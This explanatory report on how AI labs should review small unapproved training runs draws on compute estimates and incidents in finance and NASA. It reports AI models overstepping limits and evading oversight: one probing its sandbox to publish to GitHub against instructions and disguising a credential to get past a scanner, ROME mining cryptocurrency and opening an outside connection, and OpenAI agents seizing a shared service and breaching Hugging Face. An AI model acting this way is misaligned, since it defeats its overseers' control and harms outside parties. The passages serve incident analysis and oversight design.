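Changing how a model behaves is much cheaper than making it more able. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that fine-tuning, which can cost less than 0.01% of pretraining, seldom adds general capabilities. They also estimate how much extra training it takes before a general improvement stands out from noise. Their yardstick is the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, which in the data they use varies by about 1% by chance. A convincing improvement is therefore a fall of about 2%. Loss falls slowly as compute C grows, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.15), so the compute has to grow by a factor of

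0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, pretrained with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, that is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 140,000 times what the researcher's fine-tuning job used. By this measure, her job cannot have made the model noticeably cleverer in general.

Narrow skills can improve with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos show large gains on mathematics from fine-tuning with under 10% of the original training compute. They also quote a claim that one training method greatly improves performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1%. Even 0.1% would be a thousand times the compute used in the researcher's job. A reviewer with an hour to examine an unapproved three-hour fine-tune should spend most of it checking whether the model still refuses what it should, and little checking whether it has gained new abilities.

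Distillation poses a different problem because it transfers a large model's abilities to a smaller one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can produce a model of comparable capability with as little as about a tenth of the compute. One of their examples is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that a team of six trained on answers from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Such models often fall short of their teachers outside the tasks they were trained on. But at two bytes per parameter, a model of Orca's size takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. A lab may guard its flagship model's weights closely yet have no special protection for a student model that a researcher trained on the flagship's answers. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite evidence that misalignment passes from teacher to student.

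Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss enlarging a trained model and training the new parts. This saves 20% to 76% of the compute of a full training run, so the remaining training is still too large to count as a small experiment.

Longer reasoning and repeated answers need no training at all, only more inference, which is the computing a model does when it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with pretraining:

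effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, measured in powers of ten. A model pretrained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference is therefore comparable to one pretrained with about 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). On paper, that takes the model from a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk to about 60 times the threshold.

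Multiplying inference by 10,000 for one question takes little compute, though doing it for every customer would be ruinously expensive. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Ten thousand times that is 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, a third of the compute for the researcher's fine-tuning job.

Ord's main caveat is that many methods reach a plateau, after which more inference brings no improvement, though he expects labs to keep raising that plateau. More inference also helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Pistillo and Villalobos give similar figures: 100 to 1,000 times more inference substitutes for about 100 times more training, and beyond that only mathematics and coding keep improving. Extra inference doesn't change the model, so the gain lasts only while someone pays for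 the computing. After such a run, the reviewer needs to know what the researcher asked the model and what she did with the answers.

### When the model can act

An evaluation doesn't change the model, but it can still do harm if the model has tools to run code, browse or act on other systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened during limited, monitored internal use of a model the company built to work alone for very long periods.

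In one internal evaluation, OpenAI gave this model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The model instead followed the contest's own rules, which ask entrants to submit through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it away from outside systems, then found one and published its entry. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method in record-breaking entries.

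On another task, the model tried to retrieve private solutions submitted by other AI systems. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again, stating that it meant to get round the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session rather than each action separately and can halt the session. OpenAI then restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot check how often the model misbehaved.

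Training the speedrun's small language model was about as harmless as an experiment can be. The danger came from the much stronger model that did the engineering. In a scheduler's log, both models' work might look like one modest training job. That same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also during an evaluation.

A smaller model caused a similar problem during training. The technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a model for programming and other tasks that require tools. ROME has 30 billion parameters, but only 3 billion are active for any one token. The team continued the pretraining of an existing Qwen model on about 800 billion tokens and later applied RL with about 2,000 tasks. Based on the active parameters, the usual formula gives about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the continued pretraining, which is 120 times the weekend run but only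 about a seven-hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about the team's training servers, where something was probing the internal network and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the alarms kept returning across several runs with no obvious pattern. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the model had started those actions itself. It had diverted GPUs to mining and, in one case, opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone bypass the firewall, though its tasks required none of this.

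The engineers learned of the problem from the firewall. The curves they usually use to track a model's progress in training had given no warning. They believe the behaviour emerged as a side effect of RL, which is plausible, but they report no test of that explanation. Their account is a short passage in a long report on another subject, and it omits how many episodes there were and how much mining took place.

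Both projects were authorised, but they are relevant here because neither model would have behaved better without approval. Authorisation mattered more to the response. OpenAI was already monitoring its model, and the ROME team had the records it needed to trace the traffic to its own training. If that training had been an unregistered experiment, the security staff might have spent much longer looking for an outside attacker.

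### What an outsider could do anyway

Most small runs are far less worrying than these cases suggest. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than a million models on Hugging Face's public site, including over 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama. Anyone can download one and train it further. The emergent-misalignment experiments needed no privileged access, because the researchers used downloadable models or, for GPT-4o, a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells. A lab employee who repeats such an experiment on a spare server adds nothing to what the public can already do.

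The same is true of a small model trained from scratch on ordinary text. A student with a few hundred dollars could rent the hardware for the weekend run. If a lab treats every such job as a possible catastrophe, reviewers will waste time and researchers will learn to avoid the reviewers. The lab may also overlook the few jobs that matter.

This argument holds for public models, but not for everything else a job can touch. The ROME team had also built on a Qwen model that outsiders could download, but an outsider would not have been running it on that company's GPUs, from behind its firewall. And no outsider can fine-tune a model that the lab has not released. A good rule for the reviewer is to ask what this run could do that a competent stranger with a rented server could not, considering the data, the tools and the network as well as the model.

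### Six questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can find most of what she needs with six questions:

- **Which model did the run start from?** A new or public model is usually a minor concern. An unreleased one may have abilities that nobody has fully tested, and a version without its usual safeguards is worse.
- **Which data did it use?** Harmful examples are the obvious concern, but harmless ones can also weaken refusals. Answers from the lab's flagship would make the run a distillation.
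- **Which tools could the model use?** A model that only produces text for one researcher to read can do much less than one that can run code or log in to other systems.
- **Which network could it reach?** This includes the lab's internal network, which the ROME model probed, as well as the internet.
- **Where did the resulting weights go?** They may be in a private folder or on a laptop, or a colleague may have merged them into another model.
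- **Who can reach them now?** A colleague who finds an unlabelled copy may assume that it has the original's safeguards.

"Don't know" should count as a concern until someone finds out, particularly for tools and network access. The researcher may not know what her job could reach, since she probably started it from a template someone else wrote.

Two more invented cases, alongside the weekend run, show how to apply the questions. In the first, a researcher fine-tunes an unreleased 200-billion-parameter frontier model on 10 million tokens of fiction to make its prose livelier, and saves the result in a folder that 40 colleagues can open. In the second, a researcher gives the same unreleased model a browser and a code runner for an afternoon to see whether it can find errors in published datasets. The model reads and writes 5 million tokens.

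| | Weekend run | Fine-tune | Evaluation with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP | 2 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Model | New, 1 billion parameters | Unreleased frontier model | Unreleased frontier model |
| Data | Ordinary text | Fiction, effect on refusals unknown | No training data, but unvetted web pages |
| Tools | None | None | Browser and code runner |
| Network | None needed | Internal storage | Open internet |
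| New weights | Private folder | Shared folder | None |
| Who can reach them | The researcher | 40 colleagues | Nobody, as there are none |
| Order by compute | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Order by danger | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The reviewer should look at the evaluation before the weekend run, even though it used a sixtieth of the compute, because the lab may be unable to undo whatever the model did on the internet. She needs to get the session's records before anyone deletes them and find out whether the model is still running. The model may well have only read web pages, in which case she can close the matter the same day.

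The fine-tune is less urgent because the altered model has no tools and has not left the lab, but it will stay dangerous for longer if nobody deals with it. One of the 40 colleagues might connect the livelier model to a tool next month without knowing that its refusals are untested. Restricting the folder takes a minute, and the lab can then run its normal safety tests on the copy or delete it. If the researcher had put the weights on her laptop instead, the fine-tune would be the most urgent case.

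The weekend run ranks last for danger and needs only a quick check that the answers are accurate. Neither its compute nor its parameter count explains that ranking. It is the largest of the three runs, but a run that used thousands of GPUs to try a new RL method on the flagship would rank first by compute and perhaps by danger too. The weekend run's model has only 1 billion parameters, but if the 20 billion tokens of "ordinary text" turned out to be outputs that the researcher had collected from the unreleased model, the run would be a distillation. The reviewer would then have to find out what the small model had learned and who had a copy.

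## What a harmless breach says about a lab's controls

The weekend run was ranked least dangerous, and its model needs only a quick check. The missing register entry deserves more investigation. Nobody at the lab asked what the job was for or recorded it, and the same gap in controls may also allow somebody to retrain the flagship model without authorisation.

The argument for taking a harmless breach seriously has four steps:

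1. The run did no harm.
2. A control should have stopped or recorded the run, and it did neither.
3. The same control also guards more dangerous work.
4. The run is therefore evidence that the more dangerous work is poorly guarded.

The conclusion is only as good as the three claims before it, and any of them can turn out to be false.

### Where the argument can fail

A breach is often judged harmless before anyone has found out where the weights went or what the job could access. Even when that judgement is right, it matters why no harm was done. If the researcher chose a small model and ordinary text because she knew that anything bigger needed sign-off, then a rule did restrain her, although she ignored the rule about the register. If she was just curious about data ordering, the run was harmless only because of the topic she chose.

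An unauthorised weekend run doesn't necessarily mean that a lab's control failed. The lab may let anyone start a job and compare the scheduler's log with the register every Monday. If that comparison turned up the run, the control worked as intended, although two days late, but it failed if the lab found out only because a colleague happened to mention the run. How the lab found out is therefore one of the most useful facts for judging its controls.

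The claim most likely to be wrong is that the same control also guards dangerous work. A lab may store its flagship model's weights where only a few people can read them, and may require a second person to launch any RL run on them. The weekend run didn't involve these safeguards, so it provides almost no evidence about them. The reviewer has to find out which control failed and what else relies on it.

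| What let the run through | What else relies on it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler accepts jobs with no register entry | Possibly every job on the cluster, including fine-tunes of the flagship | Submit a trivial job with no entry |
| The researcher never learned the rule | Everyone who had the same induction | Ask ten recent starters what needs approval |
| A supervisor approved the run in conversation | All the work he supervises | Compare his team's jobs with the register |
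| Her account could use servers outside her project | Any model or data on those servers | List everything the account can open |

Submitting a trivial job takes a minute, though the reviewer should get written permission first. If the scheduler accepts the job, she can submit another that tries to load the flagship model's weights. If the scheduler rejects the second job, the flagship has its own control and the weekend run is minor. If it accepts both, the lab has a serious problem that the weekend run did not cause.

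Software behaves more consistently across small and large experiments than people do. A researcher who skips a form for a toy model may be careful to follow the rules for the flagship model, because people take rules more seriously when they seem to matter. The scheduler treats both jobs the same way unless somebody has programmed it not to.

### How far one breach should move the estimate

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab's controls are weak. She also thinks that, over a year, she would see an unapproved run with a probability of 80% if the controls are weak and 20% if they are sound. Then she sees one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

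P(weak | breach) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Among 100 such labs, 30 have weak controls, and 24 of those see a breach. The other 70 have sound controls, and 14 of those see one. So 24 of the 38 labs that see a breach have weak controls, which means a single harmless run roughly doubles the manager's estimate, from 30% to 63%.

All three inputs are invented, and the result depends mostly on the gap between 80% and 20%. That gap may be much smaller at a large lab. Meta's research clusters, for example, run thousands of jobs a day, and at that scale a few will get past even good controls. If a sound lab had a breach in 60% of years, one breach would raise the estimate only from 30% to 36%. A manager who is alarmed by a single unregistered job is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that well-run labs hardly ever have one.

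Further breaches add much to the evidence only if they are independent. If a researcher on another team does the same thing for unrelated reasons, and the original percentages apply again, the estimate rises to 87%. A second run by the same person through the same gap adds little.

The calculation also depends on how likely a lab is to notice a breach, and a lab that is bad at preventing unapproved runs is probably bad at noticing them too. Suppose a weak lab has such a run in 95% of years but notices it only 20% of the time, while a sound lab has one in 25% of years and notices it 80% of the time. The chance of seeing a breach in a given year is then 19% at the weak lab and 20% at the sound one. Finding a run therefore barely changes the manager's estimate, which becomes 29%. Finding none is not reassuring either, so a lab that has never found an unapproved run should check how thoroughly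 it has looked.

### Why better detection raises the count

If audits catch one unapproved run in five and this year's audits found three, the best simple estimate of the true number is 3 / 0.2, or 15. This estimate is rough, because even if each run has the same one-in-five chance of discovery, finding three is reasonably consistent with a true total anywhere from 5 to 36. Audits will also miss deliberately disguised runs more often than careless ones, so the 15 are mostly runs that nobody tried to hide.

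Now suppose the lab improves its audits until they catch two unapproved runs in five. If staff still make 15 a year, the audits will find six, and the lab will seem to have twice as many as before. If staff become more careful and make only ten, the audits will find four, up from three, even though the real number has fallen by a third.

Managers who judge teams by the number of breaches found will punish the teams that look hardest. Staff will also stop reporting their own mistakes, which is one reason some industries practise a "just culture", in which honest error and recklessness have different consequences. The count is more informative alongside the number of jobs on the cluster and an estimate of the share of breaches that audits catch. A lab can estimate that share by having trusted staff start 20 unregistered test jobs and counting how many the auditors find.

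### Near misses and disasters

Safety managers have long treated small incidents as warnings of large ones. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses, which could have hurt someone but didn't. He drew this ratio as a triangle, and the theory that grew out of his work makes the stronger claim that small and large accidents have similar causes, so a company that deals with the causes of its near misses will also prevent deaths. The claim about causes matters more here than the ratio because it is another form of the assumption that one control guards both harmless and dangerous work.

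Yorio and Moore review the dispute in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check his ratio. Fred Manuele, a prominent critic, argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without any smaller incident beforehand, and that reducing minor accidents doesn't reduce severe ones to the same degree. Taxis and colleagues found no fixed ratio in healthcare, though several studies elsewhere found a proportional pattern. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that minor and severe accidents had different causes, but Wright and van der Schaaf found that they had the same causes.

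Yorio and Moore then ran their own test on 27,446 American mines, using reports from 2000 to 2012. For each mine, they counted one year's incidents by severity and checked whether anyone died there the following year. Each additional incident without an injury was associated with 8% higher odds of a fatal year, or 2% after they adjusted for hours worked and the other types of incident. Each additional permanently disabling injury was associated with 6.6 times the odds of a fatal year, or 1.37 times after the same adjustment. For the two types in between, injuries that led to lost working days and less serious reportable injuries, the adjustment removed the link.

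An increase of 2% per incident is real but small. Ten extra incidents would raise the odds of a death by about 22%. Large mines have more near misses and more deaths, which helps explain the fall from 8%. Similarly, a lab with 3,000 researchers will have more unapproved runs than one with 100, and more chances of a serious accident, even if both are equally careful.

The mines' reports also describe more dangerous events than a missing register entry. American mines must report roof falls, explosions, floods and fires that burn for more than half an hour, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Any of these could have killed a miner in the wrong place. The nearest equivalent at a lab is a model that escapes from its sandbox and happens to damage nothing. So the study gives some support for treating such an escape as a warning, but almost none for treating every unfiled form as one. It also doesn't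 show whether fixing the causes of small incidents saves lives, because Yorio and Moore measured only whether small incidents and deaths were correlated.

### How people get used to warnings

A near miss can also make an organisation less careful. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber rings that sealed their joints. The design allowed for no damage to these rings, but hot gas damaged them on early flights. Engineers studied the damage and concluded that the remaining margin was acceptable, so the shuttle flew again. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, so they compared new damage with what earlier flights had survived instead of with the original design. In January 1986, on an unusually cold morning, a joint failed and seven astronauts died.

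Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance". In her account, NASA's staff were mostly following the agency's rules. They documented the damage, discussed it in formal reviews and accepted it openly. Her explanation doesn't depend on anyone being careless or dishonest, which makes it more troubling for a lab full of conscientious people.

If a hundred small experiments on toy models go well without being registered, that doesn't show what will happen when someone skips the register for a different kind of job. But a team that has skipped the register for a year without consequences may treat those good outcomes as proof that the register is unnecessary.

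Vaughan's account is limited as a guide to probabilities because she studied an organisation that had suffered a disaster. Many other organisations must have grown used to anomalies that really were harmless, and those cases are less likely to be written about.

### Jérôme Kerviel's small positions

The case of Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, is a well-documented example of a small breach that grew. His job was to sell a type of option to clients and hedge it, so that the bank had little to gain or lose from market movements. Instead he bet on the direction of the market and hid the bets with fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal investigation, gives the size of his unauthorised positions.

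| Date | Size of position |
|---|---|
| June 2005 to February 2006 | up to €15 million |
| From February 2006 | up to €135 million |
| Late March 2007 | €5.5 billion |
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion |

He closed his June and October 2007 positions within a few weeks or months, and by the end of that year he had a secret profit of €1.5 billion. The bank discovered his last position on 20 January 2008 and sold it over the next three days, leaving a total loss of €4.9 billion.

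Kerviel's manager had an early chance to stop him. In July 2005 the manager noticed that Kerviel was holding about €10 million of shares in the insurer Allianz overnight without a hedge. He reprimanded Kerviel informally but did not discover the fictitious trades hiding the position. He also tolerated smaller bets that Kerviel opened and closed within the day, although these weren't part of Kerviel's job. The reprimand led to no changes in the bank's systems. When the manager resigned in January 2007, the desk had no direct supervisor for two and a half months, and Kerviel began to take positions in the billions during that time.

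The investigators counted 74 occasions on which control staff had emailed about an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. The investigators linked 39 of these directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. The staff had almost always followed their procedures, but the procedures did not require them to check whether Kerviel's answers were true or to tell a superior, and mostly they did neither. Kerviel concealed the fraud mainly by entering trades and later cancelling them, and the bank had no control over such trades. The second step of the argument, that an existing control failed, would therefore have been an inaccurate description of much of the problem.

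The last two weeks of the fraud show how an alert can disappear without anyone resolving it. On 7 January 2008 a daily risk calculation produced a figure so large that staff suspected an error. A colleague asked Kerviel to explain it, and later admitted that she had not understood his reply. He cancelled the eight trades behind the figure, the alert disappeared from the dashboard, and the risk department closed the matter. On 15 January another department found the same eight trades while calculating how much capital the bank needed, and kept asking about them. Months of questions to Kerviel had failed to expose the fraud. It came to light when someone checked with the institution he had named as the other party to the trades.

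Kerviel lied repeatedly and forged seven emails, so he resembles an evader far more than a researcher who has forgotten a form. He also stood to gain financially. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), he received a €60,000 bonus for 2006 and asked for €600,000 for 2007. Almost nobody who fails to register an experiment will go on to act as he did, and his case is not evidence that small breaches usually lead to large ones.

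The bank also ran the investigation itself, and it had an interest in presenting Kerviel as so cunning that its staff could hardly have caught him. He has always maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing. Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen* describes a French government inquiry which found that the bank had been warned about its security and internal controls the year before. The 74 alerts would be easier to interpret if we knew how many his honest colleagues triggered. If a busy trader normally attracted 60 such queries a year, staff had less reason to suspect Kerviel than the total suggests.

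### Two prompt changes at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two similar breaches within three months in 2025. Both involved the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. These were changes to a public product, and they affected users immediately. Nobody was running an experiment, so the cases resemble an unapproved run only in that an employee bypassed the company's approval.

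In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed a new employee from OpenAI who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture and had made the change without asking anyone. xAI removed the instruction but does not appear to have announced any new control over who could edit the prompt.

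On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the company's code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it takes effect. This time the company began publishing Grok's system prompts, promised extra checks to stop employees changing a prompt without review, and said it would set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

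Babuschkin's explanation in February may well have been accurate, but a newcomer's ignorance could affect a public product only because one person could change it alone. An experienced employee with a grudge could have done the same. The February breach gave xAI a chance to learn this while little harm had been done. It is uncertain whether a stricter check would have prevented the May incident, since xAI did not publicly identify the person responsible or explain how they avoided the review. Someone with enough authority over the system might have bypassed the stricter check too.

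### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after a series of earlier warnings. OpenAI was running the evaluation deliberately and the models went beyond their limits, so this was not an unauthorised experiment. But before any outsider had reported damage, staff repeatedly had to judge signs that a barrier had failed, as a reviewer of a harmless run does.

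OpenAI kept many of the models it was training and testing off the open internet but let them download software through an internal service called Artifactory. In May some models began to misuse it. Their mundane tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet or working with a protein database, depended on files they couldn't reach. They tried to get the files through the service and left notes on it asking other agents for help. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Around then an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but the activity continued through June.

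On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about something scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of models' hacking ability, and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the evaluation, but it does not give their reasons.

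A week later the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and, over two days, blocked the weaknesses they had identified. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations. By the next day agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not link its own models to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

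The May incidents were harmless, but they were evidence about the controls on more dangerous work. A model looking for a missing protein file is not very frightening, but the hacking evaluation, which ran without the usual safeguards, also depended on Artifactory to keep its agents contained. Many jobs shared one set of credentials for the service. Anyone who had asked in May what else relied on Artifactory would have found the cyber evaluations. The repairs in July again dealt mainly with the weaknesses that responders had just found, and the agents soon discovered another.

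Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team at the company knew in late May that models were reaching the open internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not understand in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. Similarly, at Société Générale, the people who saw the anomalies were not the ones who could have connected them.

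Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. These failures need different remedies. The observation in May apparently never reached the people who could have used it, so staff needed a duty to report it. The alert in June did reach responders, but they let the activity continue even though they understood where it came from. They needed a rule about when to stop. OpenAI has since promised both remedies, with set triggers for escalating a model's misbehaviour and a clear statement of who may pause the work, as well as stricter monitoring.

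Staff may also have grown used to escapes. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* repeats an anonymous employee's remark to TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. This resembles Vaughan's account of NASA, which examined each anomaly carefully and kept flying. But this is only one person's remark, and it also suggests that the company wasn't ignoring the holes.

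Most of what the public knows about May and June comes from OpenAI itself. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. The decision of 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. Responders at a large lab deal with many alerts, most of them presumably trivial, and they would soon stop supporting a rule that halted an evaluation for each one.

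But when they made the decision, the alert was no longer unexplained, because they already knew that agents were using a shared service to get around the network. Stopping that one evaluation might not have prevented the breach, since other jobs relied on the same service, but it would have done little more than delay some test results. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack.

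## Whether many small runs add up to a large risk

A lab whose audits find three unapproved runs has probably missed others. Suppose there were actually a thousand over a few years, which is high but conceivable at a company whose staff start thousands of jobs a day. Like the weekend run, each was small, harmless and missing from the register. Could the thousand together do damage that no single one could?

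Whether many small runs add up to a large risk depends on what accumulates: the computing work, what the researchers learn, the chance of an accident, or the faults that many people introduce into one shared model. These accumulate in different ways, and a rule that limits one may do nothing about the others.

### Computing work

A thousand weekend runs use 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.2% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total exceeds the European Commission's rough mark for a general-purpose model, but that compute is split among a thousand models with 1 billion parameters each, all trained from random weights. Nothing one model learned carried over to the next, so the later models are no more capable than the earlier ones. At rental prices, the runs cost the lab $125,000 to $250,000, an annoying expense but little cause for alarm.

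Adding up the runs makes more sense when each one starts from the weights the previous one saved. A thousand weekend runs chained this way amount to one long run in which a single model is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Even then, the model has only 1 billion parameters, and training it would take the researcher's eight-GPU server more than 14 months of continuous use.

A chain that starts from a strong model is more worrying, although it uses less compute. Five colleagues might take turns fine-tuning a copy of the lab's flagship model, each starting from the previous person's result. The whole chain might cost about a hundred dollars. Each might test their own change while nobody tests the combined effect of all five. The danger is that faults accumulate in one model, which adding up the FLOP would not reveal.

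### Splitting a job to avoid a threshold

Someone may also deliberately split a large job so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. This is called structuring, a term from banking law. As of September 2026, American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). A drug dealer with $50,000 in cash could try to avoid the report by splitting it into six smaller deposits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring* explains that several federal appeal circuits did not treat this as a crime, which hampered prosecutions until Congress outlawed it in October 1986.

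American law has two rules on small cash transactions that add up to a large sum. An aggregation rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. A second rule, reproduced in FFIEC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, bans structuring, but it covers only people who act "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. A shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 twice in a day because the till filled up commits no offence, but the bank must still report the $12,000 if it knows about both deposits.

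FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, has considered what "knows" means when different people handle the transactions. In its example, a customer gives cash to one agent of a money-transfer company and then $7,000 to another agent, for the same recipient on the same day. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, but the company knows about both. The duty to report depends on what the institution as a whole knows, not just on what each agent knows.

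A lab is in a similar position to the money-transfer company. Each supervisor may hear about only one run, but the scheduler's log contains all of them. If a lab requires approval above some number of GPU-hours, it can apply that threshold to the total for a researcher's linked runs, meaning runs that share a model, a dataset or a purpose. Doing so doesn't accuse her of structuring, which would mean splitting the work to avoid approval. Most researchers who start ten similar runs do so because experiments come in series.

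One drawback of aggregation is that it produces more reports. Orrick (2026) describes a letter in which two members of Congress put the number of cash reports filed in 2025 at about 21.5 million. They cited a 2024 finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. They want a higher threshold, and an unread report may still deter a criminal or become useful years later. But a lab that sends reviewers a notice for every pair of similar jobs should expect most of them to go unread.

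*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines whether AI developers could evade compute thresholds by "structuring", which means dividing or disguising a large training run. It considers a developer who rents machines from cloud companies, and concludes that these companies could probably detect structuring by adding up each customer's related jobs and comparing records with one another. This conclusion assumes that fewer than ten companies could host such training, and that all of them would identify their customers and share information. Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real customers. They acknowledge that it would produce false alarms, and that it could fail if developers learned to train a large model in parts that hardly communicate.

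Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is less optimistic, partly because he assumes a developer who owns the hardware and hides it at many small sites. In his simulation, the developer could pass 10^25 FLOP with about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of doing it in one place. Passing 10^26 FLOP would cost about $3.8 billion. Much of that money would be wasted, since the model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently in one place with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest published run using these methods took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so Rahman is extrapolating a long way. He recommends tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers.

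Both papers are about organisations that evade regulators. A junior researcher at a lab has no hidden sites or second cloud company, and her employer owns the machines, runs the scheduler and can read the whole log. Structuring inside a lab, if it happens, will probably be small, such as someone splitting a 200-GPU-hour job to avoid filling in a form.

### What small experiments can teach

Knowledge can accumulate across runs that share no weights, although compute does not. If the researcher's new way of ordering data had worked, for example, the lab could have used it to train a much larger model. How much danger this accumulated knowledge adds depends on whether small experiments can lead to advances that matter at large scale.

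In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute past advances needed. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used by the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, he added up the compute used by the models trained for the original publication. Nine improvements used a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though several of those needed hundreds or thousands of GPUs for a short time.

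The Transformer, the most influential item on the list, was also one of those that took the least compute. The experiments behind this 2017 design, on which Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are based, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a third of the weekend run, on a single machine with eight GPUs. By Barnett's figures, four other improvements with measurable compute also used less than the weekend run, and none of the five needed more powerful hardware than the researcher's server. He estimates that if a regulator had limited researchers to eight H100 chips, or to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019, about half of the 36 improvements would still have been possible.

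The more recent entries used far more compute. If the negligible cases are left out, the compute behind an improvement grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Eight of the 36 entries date from 2024. The smallest used as much compute as 23 weekend runs, and the other seven each used the equivalent of at least 550. Small experiments may have become less productive as researchers used up the easy ideas, or researchers may have used more compute because they had it. Barnett points out that they could often have managed with less.

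His method also leaves out most failed experiments, which go unpublished, and all of the closed labs' own discoveries. It therefore cannot show how many small experiments fail for each one that succeeds, and a manager would need that ratio to estimate the value or danger of a thousand unregistered runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead asked how much such improvements help at different scales. They tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. They took a small Transformer, swapped individual components for older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the Transformer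 design itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

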